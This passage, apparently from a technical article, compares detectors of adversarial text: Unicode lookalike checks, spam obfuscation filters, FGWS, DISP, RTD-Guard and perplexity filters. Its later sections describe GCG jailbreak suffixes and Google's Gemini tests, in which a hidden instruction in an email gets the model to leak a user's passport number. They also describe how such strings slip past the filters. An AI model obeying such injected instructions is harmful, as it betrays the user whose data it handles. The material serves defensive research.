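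Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for programs that look for intruders in a computer's activity logs. He assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. A detector that missed nothing and raised a false alarm on one record in 100,000 would be right in about two thirds of its alarms. He also grouped the records into 100,000 events a day. A false alarm on one event in a thousand would then mean 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and he thought nobody would care about the alarms at that point. He admitted that his frequencies were guesses, but the argument depends only on attacks being rare.

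Axelsson also expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore all of them, including the real ones, even if there were few enough to investigate. He mentions old advice to get past burglar alarms in the daytime, when the staff are used to false ones.

The frequency of attacks varies enormously between systems, and a defender should estimate it before buying or building anything. A count of OOV words that is useless as an alarm on a search box might be quite useful on a complaints form targeted by a determined group of trolls. Where attacks are rare, the defender needs signs that almost never appear in honest text.

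### Characters that do not belong

A deliberate misspelling made of ordinary letters looks like any other typo. But some disguised words contain characters that hardly anyone types by accident, such as an invisible character in the middle of the word or a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one. A program can look for these without a word list.

The usual starting point is *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), a technical standard from the Unicode Consortium, which assigns a number to every character in the world's writing systems. The standard covers invisible characters, lookalike characters and text that mixes scripts such as Latin, Greek and Cyrillic.

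Invisible characters are the simplest case, because Unicode marks the characters that normally have no visible form. A detector for English text can flag any of them that appears between two letters, but this rule doesn't work for every language. Persian uses an invisible "non-joiner" to keep two letters from connecting, and in one of the Unicode Consortium's examples, adding it changes a word meaning "names of" into one meaning "a letter". Malayalam and Sinhala also need such characters, and the Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka" contains one. For these languages, the standard gives patterns for where the characters may appear.

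To find lookalikes, a program reduces each string to what the standard calls a skeleton. For text that runs from left to right, this takes four steps:

1. Split accented letters into a plain letter and an accent.
2. Delete the invisible characters.
3. Replace every character with the representative of its group of lookalikes, so that the Cyrillic "с" becomes a Latin "c".
4. Split accented letters again, in case the replacements introduced any.

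Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are the same. The standard's example is "paypal" with Cyrillic letters in place of both a's.

The word-counting detector can use skeletons to find disguised words. If an OOV word has the same skeleton as a word on the list, somebody has probably disguised the listed word. "Beautiful" with a Cyrillic "е" fails the lookup but matches the skeleton of "beautiful", while a surname or drug name that fails the lookup usually matches nothing. The detector has to compare skeletons with skeletons, because the letter that represents a group is not always the one a reader would expect. For instance, the digit 1 becomes a small L, so "V1agra" turns into "Vlagra" and fails to match "Viagra". The Consortium warns against using skeletons as cleaned-up text for the same reason.

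The mixed-script test checks each word separately. Each character is used in one or more scripts, and the program looks for a script shared by every character in the word. If there is none, the word is mixed. "Circle" written with three Cyrillic letters and three Latin ones fails. Digits, punctuation and symbols count as belonging to every script, so "Circ1e" passes, and so would "for$ce", one of Charmer's edits. A word written entirely in Cyrillic lookalikes, such as "scope", also passes, although its skeleton reveals the substitution.

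Honest writers also mix scripts, as in "Toys-Я-Us", "HλLF-LIFE" and "Teχ", which the standard allows only under its more permissive settings. The Unicode Consortium also warns that flagging every string that has a lookalike in another script will catch many legitimate strings, because so many Latin words can be imitated letter by letter in Cyrillic. It wrote the rules for identifiers such as domain names and e-mail addresses, where a system can be strict, and a character excluded there may still be acceptable in running text. English messages often quote Russian sentences, so the test should run on single words.

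If honest text very rarely contains such characters, one of them is enough for an alarm. Suppose that one word in 100,000 in ordinary traffic mixes scripts by accident or for fun. A detector that flagged any mixed word would then have a false positive rate of 0.2% on texts of 200 words. If one input in a thousand were an attack and every attack used a mixed word, a third of the alarms would be real, compared with 1% in the earlier example. The rate of one in 100,000 is only an illustration, and a defender would have to measure the real one. The assumption that every attack uses a mixed word is more doubtful, since an attacker can avoid these characters altogether, and Charmer did nearly as well without any unusual characters.

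### Disguised words as one sign among many

Spam filters offer the best evidence that this kind of sign can be useful in practice, although the text they check is much more likely to be adversarial. In *Exploiting spammers' tactics of obfuscations for better corporate level spam filtering*, presented at the 2006 Virus Bulletin conference, Sharma and Lewis of the mail-security company Proofpoint described a detector of disguised words that they had added to a working filter. They considered restoring the hidden words first, but Proofpoint handled tens of millions of e-mails a day and the best restoration program processed only 240 letters a second. Recognising that a word was disguised took much less computation, although an earlier method based on counting edits had been only 75% accurate.

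Their detector distinguished among OOV words. It used a list of 727 words that spammers often disguise, such as "mortgage" and "Viagra", and checked five properties of each word in a message: its number of symbols, its number of digits away from the ends, its length, whether it appeared in a dictionary of 12,000 common words, and its similarity to the nearest word on the list of 727.

The measure of resemblance ignores the order of the letters. Strip the symbols from the suspicious word, count the letters it shares with the listed word, and divide by the number of letters in both words together, counting shared letters once:

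$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{shared}}{\text{length}_1 + \text{length}_2 - \text{shared}}.$$

"Mrogtgae" shares all eight letters with "mortgage", so its similarity score is 8/(8 + 8 − 8) = 1. "Mortal" shares five and scores 5/(8 + 6 − 5), or about 0.56. Counting single-letter edits would not separate the two, since both are three edits away from "mortgage". Without its symbols, "Vi!@gra" becomes "Vigra" and scores 5/6, or about 0.83, against "Viagra". One rule the detector derived from its training words treated a similarity above 0.71 together with more than one symbol as strong evidence of a disguise, and "Vi!@gra" meets both conditions.

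The detector was trained on 67,907 hand-collected disguised words and 250,000 words from legitimate mail, and it classified around 96% of words correctly. If the test words had the same proportions, though, a program that labeled every word legitimate would have scored 79%. If the detector's 4% error rate also held for legitimate words, it would raise about eight false alarms in a legitimate e-mail of 200 words.

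Sharma and Lewis avoided this problem by using the detector only as one source of evidence for the main filter. The detector gave each word a score between 0 and 1, and passed scores above 0.7 to the main filter as weak evidence and scores above 0.9 as strong evidence. The main filter learned from sorted mail how much weight to give this evidence alongside the message's other features. In a test on 400,000 spams and 112,000 legitimate messages, this halved the number of spams that got through, with almost no additional false positives.

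Overall accuracy rose by only 0.3 percentage points according to the talk's slides, or 0.2 according to its abstract. Because the filter was already very good, such a small gain is compatible with a large drop in missed spam. If false positives stayed constant, a gain of 0.3 points on 512,000 messages means about 1,500 fewer mistakes, so missed spam messages would have fallen from roughly 3,000 to 1,500.

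Two features of spam made this easier than the general problem. First, about 78% of the test messages were spam, so a sign only ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail would have put the odds of spam at about 35 to 1. Second, the defenders knew which words their opponents wanted to hide. Someone attacking a sentiment classifier will misspell whichever word matters in a given sentence, such as "beautiful" in one review and "downbeat" in the next. The defender could still list the words that influence the classifier most and look for misspellings of them, but the list would be longer than 727 words and would include many common words that honest people often misspell.

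## Scoring rare and out-of-place words

A detector can score how rare each word is in the kind of text the target model usually receives, or how badly the word fits its neighbours. These scores can reveal substitutions that a word list cannot catch. If an attacker replaces "smart" with "impertinent" in a film review, both words are in the dictionary and consist of ordinary letters, but reviewers seldom write "impertinent", and hardly ever where "smart" would fit.

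### Swapping rare words for common ones

Mozes and colleagues, whose error rates served above as the example of mostly false alarms, built a detector that relies on rarity. They call the method frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS). The defender needs the target's training text, a source of near-synonyms, and the target's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to each possible answer. The detector works in four steps:

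1. Look up how often each word $x$ of the input text $X$ occurs in the training text, and take the natural logarithm of that count, $\phi(x)$.
2. Select every word for which $\phi(x)$ is below a frequency threshold $\delta$.
3. Collect near-synonyms of each selected word and put the most frequent one in its place, but only if it is more frequent than the word itself. This gives a second text, $X'$.
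4. Run the target on both texts. If $y$ is its answer to $X$, flag the text when

$$f(X)_y - f(X')_y > \gamma,$$

where $f(\cdot)_y$ is the target's confidence in that answer and $\gamma$ is the largest drop that the defender tolerates. The near-synonyms come from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, and from GloVe, a set of numerical codes in which words that occur in similar contexts lie close together.

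One of the paper's examples starts with "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", which the target labelled positive with 99.9% confidence. An attack changed "smart sweet" to "impertinent odoriferous", and the label became negative with 56.3% confidence. Both new words were rare, and FGWS happened to replace them with "smart" and "sweet". The target was then 99.9% sure again that the review was positive, so its confidence in "negative" had dropped by about 56 points. (A human reader would hardly recover "smart" and "sweet" from the altered review, so the example stretches the definition of adversarial text.)

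FGWS can restore the original label without recovering the original words. In another review, an attack replaced "bothersome" with "galling", which changed the label from negative to positive. FGWS then replaced "galling" with "annoying", and the label went back to negative.

Unlike a plain count of rare words, the confidence test also protects honest writers with a large vocabulary. FGWS will replace an "odoriferous" that a critic wrote in earnest, but it flags the text only if the replacement lowers the target model's confidence by more than $\gamma$.

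### How much rarer the substitutes are

The method works only if attackers tend to replace words with rarer ones. Mozes and colleagues checked this for four attacks on RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT. The "random" attack replaces randomly chosen words with random synonyms. The "prioritized" attack also picks words at random, but uses the synonym that most reduces RoBERTa's confidence in the correct answer. The "genetic" attack improves a pool of altered texts over many rounds, and PWWS chooses words and synonyms by their effect on RoBERTa. The researchers ran all four attacks on SST-2's short film reviews and IMDb's much longer ones.

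The table gives mean log frequencies. The effect size is the difference between the means for the replaced words and their substitutes, divided by the typical spread of the values. By convention, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

| Reviews and attack | Replaced words | All substitutes | Effect size | Substitutes, OOV left out | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, random | 7.6 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
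| IMDb, prioritized | 7.6 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| IMDb, genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| IMDb, PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| SST-2, random | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| SST-2, prioritized | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| SST-2, genetic | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| SST-2, PWWS | 4.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

A gap of 1 on this scale means a factor of about 2.7 in frequency. On IMDb, the PWWS substitutes were typically a twelfth as frequent as the words they replaced, or a seventh as frequent with the OOV words left out. On SST-2, leaving out the OOV words shrank the gap much more. The genetic attack's remaining substitutes there were about half as frequent as the words they replaced.

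These means can also be used to estimate roughly how many substitutes were OOV. In the paper's examples, OOV words have a log frequency of 0. If the means were calculated the same way, about 47% of the genetic attack's substitutes were OOV on SST-2 (1 − 1.9/3.6), compared with about 8% on IMDb (1 − 3.7/4.0). A word list would therefore miss most of this attack's substitutes in long reviews like those in IMDb.

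The random attack produced the largest gaps even though it never queries the target model. Most common words have rarer synonyms, so almost anyone who rewrites a text with a thesaurus will make its words rarer. Rarity is therefore a sign that someone has replaced words, whether or not the replacements mislead a model, which is another reason to add the confidence test.

### What FGWS catches and misses

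On IMDb, FGWS caught 76.4% of the successful PWWS attacks, 81.5% of the genetic ones, 83.5% of the random ones and 92.0% of the prioritized ones, with a false positive rate of 9.3%. The 92.0% is probably inflated, because the researchers chose the frequency threshold using the prioritized attack.

On SST-2 the detector caught only 57.0% to 74.7% of adversarial texts, with a false positive rate of 11.4%. One likely reason is the narrower frequency gap. Another is that replacing even one unaltered word in a short sentence can change the classifier's prediction. When Mozes and colleagues applied the swaps to unaltered reviews, RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 1.8 points on SST-2 but by only 0.2 points on IMDb.

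With $\gamma$ set to allow a false positive rate of about 1% or 5%, FGWS caught between 33.6% and 90.0% of the attacks on IMDb and between 31.7% and 67.2% on SST-2, depending on the attack and the limit. A system that is rarely attacked needs a much lower false positive rate. If one input in a thousand were an attack, a detector that caught a third of attacks at a 1% false positive rate would raise about 30 false alarms for each attack it caught. At a 5% rate, a detector that matched the best result, 90.0%, would raise about 55.

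Names cause false alarms here, as they do for a count of OOV words. In an unaltered review that mentions a Tony Hawk skating video, FGWS replaced his name with "kevin pitch" and replaced "shore techno" with "sea music". The target model's prediction then switched from negative to positive, so FGWS wrongly flagged the review as adversarial.

FGWS missed attacks in the paper's examples for different reasons. In one horror film review, changing a single word, "old killings" to "ancient killings", turned the answer from negative to positive. FGWS replaced nothing, presumably because "ancient", which occurs about 160 times in the training reviews, was too common to fall below the threshold. An attacker could choose such words on purpose, but attacks restricted to equally frequent substitutes had fewer candidates and did less damage.

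In another review, PWWS had replaced "magic" with "deception" and "hard to resist" with "laborious to hold". FGWS kept these substitutions and changed the reviewer's own word "unmistakable" to "subtle". The target model's confidence in its wrong answer rose from 84.4% to 97.8%.

### How much signal lies outside OOV words

To separate the effect of rare words from that of unknown ones, Mozes and colleagues built a simpler detector that replaces only the OOV words, swapping each for a randomly chosen related word from the training vocabulary. They compared it with FGWS on two older kinds of classifier, CNN and LSTM. The table gives the CNN results as F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged texts that are attacks. A perfect score is 100.

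| Attack | IMDb, OOV words only | IMDb, FGWS | SST-2, OOV words only | SST-2, FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.2 | 83.5 | 71.4 | 69.2 |
| Prioritized | 71.5 | 89.3 | 54.8 | 67.8 |
| Genetic | 37.9 | 83.5 | 49.9 | 60.3 |
| PWWS | 45.4 | 83.9 | 55.1 | 63.9 |

If both detectors flagged 10% of the untouched reviews and half of the test texts were attacks, an F1 score of 37.9 means that the OOV-only detector caught about 26% of the genetic attacks on IMDb, while 83.5 means that FGWS caught about 79%. For this attack, which searches for good synonyms, most of the detectable signal in these long reviews came from words that were in the target model's vocabulary but rare in its training data. On SST-2, where more of the substitutes were OOV, FGWS had a smaller lead, and it scored lower than the OOV-only detector on the random attack.

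The comparison is somewhat unfair to the simpler detector, which picks any related word as a replacement, while FGWS picks the most frequent one. Some of FGWS's lead may therefore come from better replacements rather than from having more words it can replace.

FGWS can't replace the word list either. "Beuatiful" is rare, but a dictionary of synonyms has no entry for it, so FGWS may have no replacement for it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, left FGWS out of their tests on misspelled text for this reason. In their tests on word-level attacks, which used equal numbers of attacked and ordinary texts, FGWS classified between 71% and 90% of the texts correctly, depending on the target, the text set and the attack.

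### Judging a word by its neighbours

FGWS looks up each word's frequency and ignores the rest of the sentence. It therefore has little evidence of a typo that turns "best" into "beast", since neither word is rare. A spelling checker will also accept "beast", but anyone who reads "Old-form moviemaking at its beast" will see that the writer didn't mean it. In *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained a detector called DISP to notice such words from their context.

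DISP uses BERT to represent each token as a vector that depends on the surrounding tokens. A simple classifier then labels the token altered or unaltered. To make training examples, the researchers added, dropped or swapped letters in ordinary reviews, and replaced words with random ones or ones with similar embeddings. A second BERT model uses the two tokens on either side of each flagged token to estimate the original, and DISP puts in the closest word it can find.

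Zhou and colleagues compared the detector with a spelling checker on the same kinds of alteration. The table gives the share of altered words each one found and the share of its flags that were correct.

| Reviews and alteration | Checker: words found | Checker: correct flags | DISP: words found | DISP: correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, added letter | 94% | 51% | 89% | 97% |
| SST-2, similar word | 16% | 15% | 55% | 48% |
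| IMDb, added letter | 94% | 4% | 51% | 92% |
| IMDb, similar word | 14% | 1% | 21% | 20% |

When attackers added a letter to words in the long IMDb reviews, the spelling checker raised about 23 flags for each altered word it found. DISP found only about half of these words, but nearly all of its flags were right. Context evidently helps distinguish an altered word from an accidental typo or an unfamiliar name. It helps much less when the attacker replaces a word with a similar one. On IMDb, four out of five flags for such replacements were wrong.

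Missed words also limited how well DISP restored the target's answers. On SST-2, the attacks lowered BERT's accuracy from 92.3% to 63.5%, and DISP raised it to 80.8%. Accuracy reached 84.3% when the researchers put the original word back wherever DISP had flagged an altered one. Poor replacements therefore lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points, and alterations that DISP missed presumably account for most of the remaining 8-point gap. Some replacements were very poor. For example, DISP changed the last word of "My reaction in a word: disapponitment" to "that", and the target classified the review as positive.

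These tests used the same kinds of alteration as the training. On the four attacks that Mozes and colleagues used, DISP caught between 63.6% and 87.8% of adversarial texts on IMDb, with a false positive rate of 9.4%, and FGWS did better on every attack. On SST-2 the two were close, and DISP was ahead on the random attack, with 66.2% against 61.3%. In the "impertinent odoriferous" review, DISP changed "impertinent" to "little" but left "odoriferous" unchanged, which was enough to restore the positive label with 79.3% confidence.

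The bigger drawback is that DISP has to learn from examples of attacks. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) compare detectors in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* and note that DISP needs such examples for both training and tuning, while FGWS needs them only for tuning. A defender who doesn't know what the next attack will look like would prefer a detector that needs no examples.

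### A model already trained to spot replacements

ELECTRA, a language model that Google released in 2020, was trained on a task close to spotting out-of-place words. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) describes the procedure. A small model, the generator, receives text in which 15% of the tokens are hidden and fills the gaps with plausible guesses. A larger model, the discriminator, then learns to identify which tokens came from the generator. After training, the developers discard the generator and adapt the discriminator to other tasks.

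Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, noticed that a synonym attack does much the same thing as the generator, since it also puts plausible words in the place of original ones. Their detector, published in March 2026, uses ELECTRA's discriminator without any further training. For each token of the input $x$, the discriminator gives a probability that somebody has replaced it. RTD-Guard then covers the five most suspicious tokens with a neutral "mask" token, which gives a second text, $x^m$. It runs the target on both texts and calculates

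$$S = \big(f(x)_c - f(x^m)_c\big)^2,$$

where $c$ is the target's answer to the text as it arrived. The researchers flag a text if $S$ is above 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3 in the target's confidence. Because of the square, a rise in confidence counts as much as a fall, while FGWS counts only falls.

One example is a news item about a cycling race at the Athens Olympics, which the target correctly filed under sports. The attack replaced eleven words, for example changing "women" to "females", "individual" to "capita" and "Wednesday" to "Domingos". The target then filed the item under science and technology, with 63% confidence. RTD-Guard's five masks covered fewer than half of the replaced words, but the target again filed the item under sports, with 98% confidence. Its confidence in the wrong answer dropped by at least 0.61, so $S$ was at least 0.37, four times the threshold.

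The method relies on the target giving the same answer for an ordinary text after its least natural tokens are masked. According to Zhu, Li and colleagues, these tokens are mostly names, rare terms and connecting words, which seldom decide the answer. Detectors that use the target's internal state, such as *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), instead mask the words most important to the target's prediction. Masking also avoids the kind of error that FGWS made with Tony Hawk, because it removes a name without substituting a misleading word.

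The researchers tested RTD-Guard on attacked texts from Yoo and colleagues' benchmark. The attacks targeted BERT, and the texts were news items (AG-News), film reviews (IMDb) and restaurant reviews (Yelp). The attacks were PWWS, TextFooler, TF-adj and BAE. TextFooler replaces important words with close synonyms, TF-adj is a version of TextFooler with stricter rules on fluency, and BAE has a language model propose words that suit the context. The table gives the share of attacks caught at a false positive rate of 10%.

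| Attack | AG-News: FGWS | AG-News: RTD-Guard | IMDb: FGWS | IMDb: RTD-Guard | Yelp: FGWS | Yelp: RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 82.4% | 97.5% | 84.6% | 98.5% | 84.7% | 99.1% |
| PWWS | 91.0% | 98.1% | 88.2% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 97.6% |
| BAE | 65.0% | 98.1% | 62.1% | 98.0% | 62.4% | 98.9% |
| TF-adj | 64.1% | 100% | 72.6% | 96.3% | 79.7% | 100% |

FGWS did worst against BAE, probably because BAE uses a language model to choose words that suit the context, and those words need not be rare. RTD-Guard's performance hardly dropped against BAE, and the choice of mask made little difference to it either. On AG-News, its detection stayed above 95% whether the researchers deleted the suspicious tokens, replaced them with UNK or had a language model fill the gaps. Perplexity, which scores the whole text by how badly a language model (here the older GPT-2) predicts it, caught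 only 14% to 70% of the same attacks.

A false positive rate of 10% is still far too high for a system that is seldom attacked. RTD-Guard may well do better with a stricter threshold, but the published catch rates are all for 10%, so a defender would have to measure the catch rate at lower false positive rates on their own traffic.

RTD-Guard needs little computation. It queries the target twice, and a deployed system makes one of those queries anyway. On 2,444 news items it took 35.3 seconds, compared with 8.9 seconds for the target alone and 78.3 for FGWS. Using a discriminator with 14 million parameters instead of 335 million cut the time to 28.8 seconds, and RTD-Guard still caught at least 90.9% of the adversarial texts from each attack. Detectors that test every word need much more computation. In the basic version of the detector that Zhang and colleagues propose, a language model replaces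 each word in turn with three candidates and the target classifies every version, which takes 600 queries for a 200-word text. However, that detector does work on misspelled text, and it classified between 89% and 97% of texts correctly in tests with two character-level attacks.

Zhu, Li and colleagues did not test RTD-Guard on misspellings. They argue that spelling checkers can easily filter character-level attacks. But the checker in the DISP experiments raised far too many false flags on long reviews to serve as a filter, and it would accept "beast" in place of "best". ELECTRA's discriminator might flag "beast", and perhaps "beuatiful". However, the tokenizer splits a misspelled word into several tokens, so one or two typos could use up all five masks.

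The researchers also left out attacks that rephrase whole sentences, which they consider too unreliable to be a serious threat. They left out the SST-2 part of the benchmark as well. Half of its reviews have 16 words or fewer, so five masks could cover nearly a third of a typical review, and the target might change its answer even if nobody had altered the text. For text in other languages, the defender needs a discriminator trained on that language.

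## Scoring improbable sequences in prompts to language models

An attack on a chatbot, unlike one on a film-review classifier, is often a request that the model would normally refuse, with added text that makes the model comply. This is known as a jailbreak. In the best-known automatic version, a program tries out tokens until it finds a string that works. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) prints one such string, which ends "instruct Mans tutorial matching sentence fiction". A human reader still understands the request before the string, so the whole prompt counts as adversarial text. As Jain and colleagues point out, nobody checks these prompts by eye, so the attacker gains little by making the string look natural.

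A word list doesn't help much here because most of these words are in the dictionary and the model's tokenizer has tokens for all of them. The string stands out because hardly anybody would write those words in that order.

### Perplexity, with a short example

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, based on the tokens before it. Perplexity combines the probabilities of the tokens that actually came. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens,

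$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right),$$

where $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability of token $t$ given everything before it. This is the same as multiplying the $n$ probabilities, dividing 1 by the product and taking the $n$th root. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it had to pick one of ten equally likely tokens each time.

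A model might give the four words of "the film was beautiful" probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.02. Their product is 0.00004, or one in 25,000, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 25,000, which is 12.6. If the last word is misspelled as "beuatiful", the model could split it into "be", "ua", "ti" and "ful", with probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001, 0.05 and 0.5. (The last one is high because "ful" is easy to guess by then.) The text now has seven tokens and the product is one in 200 billion, so the perplexity is the seventh root of 200 billion, which is 41.

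The typo more than triples the perplexity of a four-word text. In a 200-token text, the same four fragments would raise perplexity only from 20 to 20.8. A perplexity filter flags texts that score above a threshold, and no usable threshold would separate 20 from 20.8.

### How a long prompt hides gibberish

Averaging can also hide a whole string of gibberish. Suppose 20 tokens in a row are gibberish with a perplexity of 5,000 and the rest of the prompt has a perplexity of 20. If $s$ is the gibberish's share of the tokens, the perplexity of the whole prompt is $20^{1-s} \times 5000^{s}$. The perplexity is therefore 316 for a prompt of 40 tokens, 35 for one of 200 and 21 for one of 2,000.

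The perplexity of ordinary text varies by much more than the difference between 20 and 35. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), a work on attacks through retrieved documents, reports a mean perplexity of 29.0 and a standard deviation of 101.1 for 495 unaltered passages from a question-answering collection. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so a spread that wide must come from a minority of these passages with scores in the hundreds.

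A windowed filter avoids averaging over the whole prompt by cutting it into short windows, scoring each one and keeping the highest score. With windows of ten tokens, a run of 20 gibberish tokens always fills at least one window completely. The highest score in the example is therefore 5,000, regardless of the prompt's length.

Windows are much less useful for detecting a single typo. A window containing "Beuatiful" and six ordinary tokens would score about 44, far below 5,000 and no higher than a foreign surname might score. Windows also bring back the problem that longer texts have more chances to trigger a false alarm. If one ordinary window in a thousand exceeds the threshold, the filter wrongly flags 0.4% of 40-token prompts but 18% of 2,000-token documents.

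The padding need not be deliberate. Some website owners run "tarpits", which feed endless pages of machine-made nonsense to the programs that collect training text for AI models. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested whether a perplexity filter would remove such pages. With the HTML tags left in, 68.1% of the pages from one tarpit, whose nonsense came from a generator trained on books, passed the filter. Once the researchers removed the tags, only 1.2% passed. HTML tags are so predictable that they had pulled the average down to the level of ordinary writing. (The data pipelines in that study remove the tags before any quality filter runs, so in practice they would have caught the pages.)

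A defender should therefore score only the text an outsider could have written, excluding markup and the operator's instructions. For a similar reason, *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) left the example ciphers out of the perplexity calculation in its experiments with enciphered prompts.

### The early test and the prompts it stopped by mistake

Jain and colleagues tried both filters on GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an attack from earlier in 2023 by Zou and colleagues. The attack adds 20 tokens to a harmful request and improves them over 500 rounds, using two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, to judge the candidates. Without a filter, the resulting strings made Vicuna comply with 79% of the requests and Guanaco with 96%. The attack did much worse on some other models.

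Each model computed the perplexity of its own input. The researchers set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests in plain English, so that none of these requests would be flagged without an added string. The windowed filter scored windows of ten tokens, and its threshold was the highest window score in AdvBench.

Both filters caught every attacked prompt, except that the whole-prompt filter missed 1% of them on one of the five models. The whole-prompt filter probably did so well because the requests were short. An added string of 20 tokens makes up a large part of a one-sentence prompt, but it would have been much harder to find at the end of a long document.

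The researchers then ran the filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of requests used to test how helpful a chatbot is. The table gives the share of these harmless prompts that each filter blocked.

| Model | Whole-prompt filter | Windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
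| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Jain and colleagues round this to one prompt in ten and call such a loss untenable. They suggest using the filter only to decide which prompts need further treatment. If one prompt in a thousand were an attack, the windowed filter would raise almost 90 false alarms for each real attack, even if it caught every attack.

The method for setting the threshold probably explains part of this. AdvBench requests are short and similar in form, so they capture little of the variety in honest prompts. A threshold equal to the maximum also depends on a single prompt, the oddest in the collection, which may be why the false positive rate for the same instructions ranged from 2.5% to 16.2% between models. Setting the threshold to give a chosen false positive rate on a sample of ordinary prompts would have avoided both problems.

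A perplexity filter could use a higher threshold and still catch most GCG strings. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports that Alon and Kamfonas found a perplexity above 1,000 in nearly 90% of these strings. But a higher threshold makes the filter even less likely to detect a few misspelled words.

### Google's test on Gemini

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind set the false positive rate first. They tested attacks that reach the model through text written by someone else. A user asks Gemini, Google's language model, to summarise the latest email. The email contains hidden instructions to send the user's passport number to the attacker. The filter computed perplexity for the retrieved email alone, so the rest of the conversation couldn't dilute the score.

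The researchers generated malicious emails in three ways. Beam Search, like GCG, adds a string of random-looking tokens. Actor Critic and TAP use language models to write and revise instructions in readable English. The threshold allowed a false positive rate of 1% on a set of 1,000 spam emails that contained no such instructions.

At that threshold, the filter caught 75% of the Beam Search attacks on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75% of those on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught none of the readable attacks on either model, as expected of a score that measures only how unusual the wording is. Pratap and colleagues similarly got no alarms in 3,000 trials with readable jailbreaks.

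The catch rates for Beam Search seem to be based on very few attacks. A rate of 68.75% is 11 out of 16, and in the later tests on Gemini 2.0 each method produced fewer than 20 malicious texts. With 16 attacks, a single detection changes the rate by about six points. In a separate comparison of window lengths, 20 tokens worked best, catching 81% of the attacks with no false alarms and 90.5% at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Those rates would fit 17 and 19 attacks out of 21.

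A 75% catch rate also overstates the protection, because the attacker can choose which text to send. If a filter catches 12 of 16 strings, the attacker needs only one of the remaining four. On Gemini 2.0, the researchers again set the filter to a false positive rate of 1%, but reported how often the best text from each method succeeded. The best Beam Search text still extracted the passport number in 97.8% of the test conversations, even though it was built without taking the filter into account. The best TAP text succeeded in 99.8%.

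Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so a single threshold may not suit every topic. Their false positive rate doesn't show how serious this problem is, because spam is mostly sales talk, whereas an engineer's inbox is full of error logs and links. An assistant that handles such mail would probably need a separate threshold for code.

Measuring perplexity may take almost no extra computation. The target model already computes token probabilities, so a system that keeps them needs no second model.

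### A running total in place of windows

Jain's group tested strings of 5, 10 and 20 tokens and found that a 10-token window worked best on average, while Google's researchers preferred 20. A defender who doesn't know how long the attacker's string will be can only guess which window length to use. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) avoid this choice by keeping a running total.

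Their detector doesn't use the probability of the token that came. It uses the model's uncertainty just before that token, measured as entropy:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t}),$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Entropy is low when one continuation is nearly certain and high when many are plausible. For a baseline, the detector takes the typical entropy and spread in the system prompt, which is the fixed set of instructions that the operator puts before every conversation. It then expresses each $H_t$ in the user's text as a number of spreads above or below the baseline, $Z_t$, and updates the total:

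$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t).$$

The alarm goes off when the total $W_t$ reaches a threshold. For example, the values 0.5, −0.8, 0.3 and −0.4 give totals of 0.5, 0, 0.3 and 0. If the next three values are 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5, the total climbs to 1.2, 2.1 and 3.6. The total soon falls back after a brief jump in the values but keeps climbing if they stay high. The last point at which it was zero indicates where the added string begins.

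The test used 1,012 attacks, many of them designed to be fluent, and 1,012 ordinary prompts that the researchers had picked to have similar perplexities. On Llama-2-7B, an attack had a higher whole-prompt perplexity than an ordinary prompt only 46% of the time, slightly below chance. The selection made that result almost inevitable, so it doesn't indicate how well perplexity would work on normal traffic. The test does show that a defender can easily collect harmless prompts, including multilingual ones, that look just as improbable as attacks.

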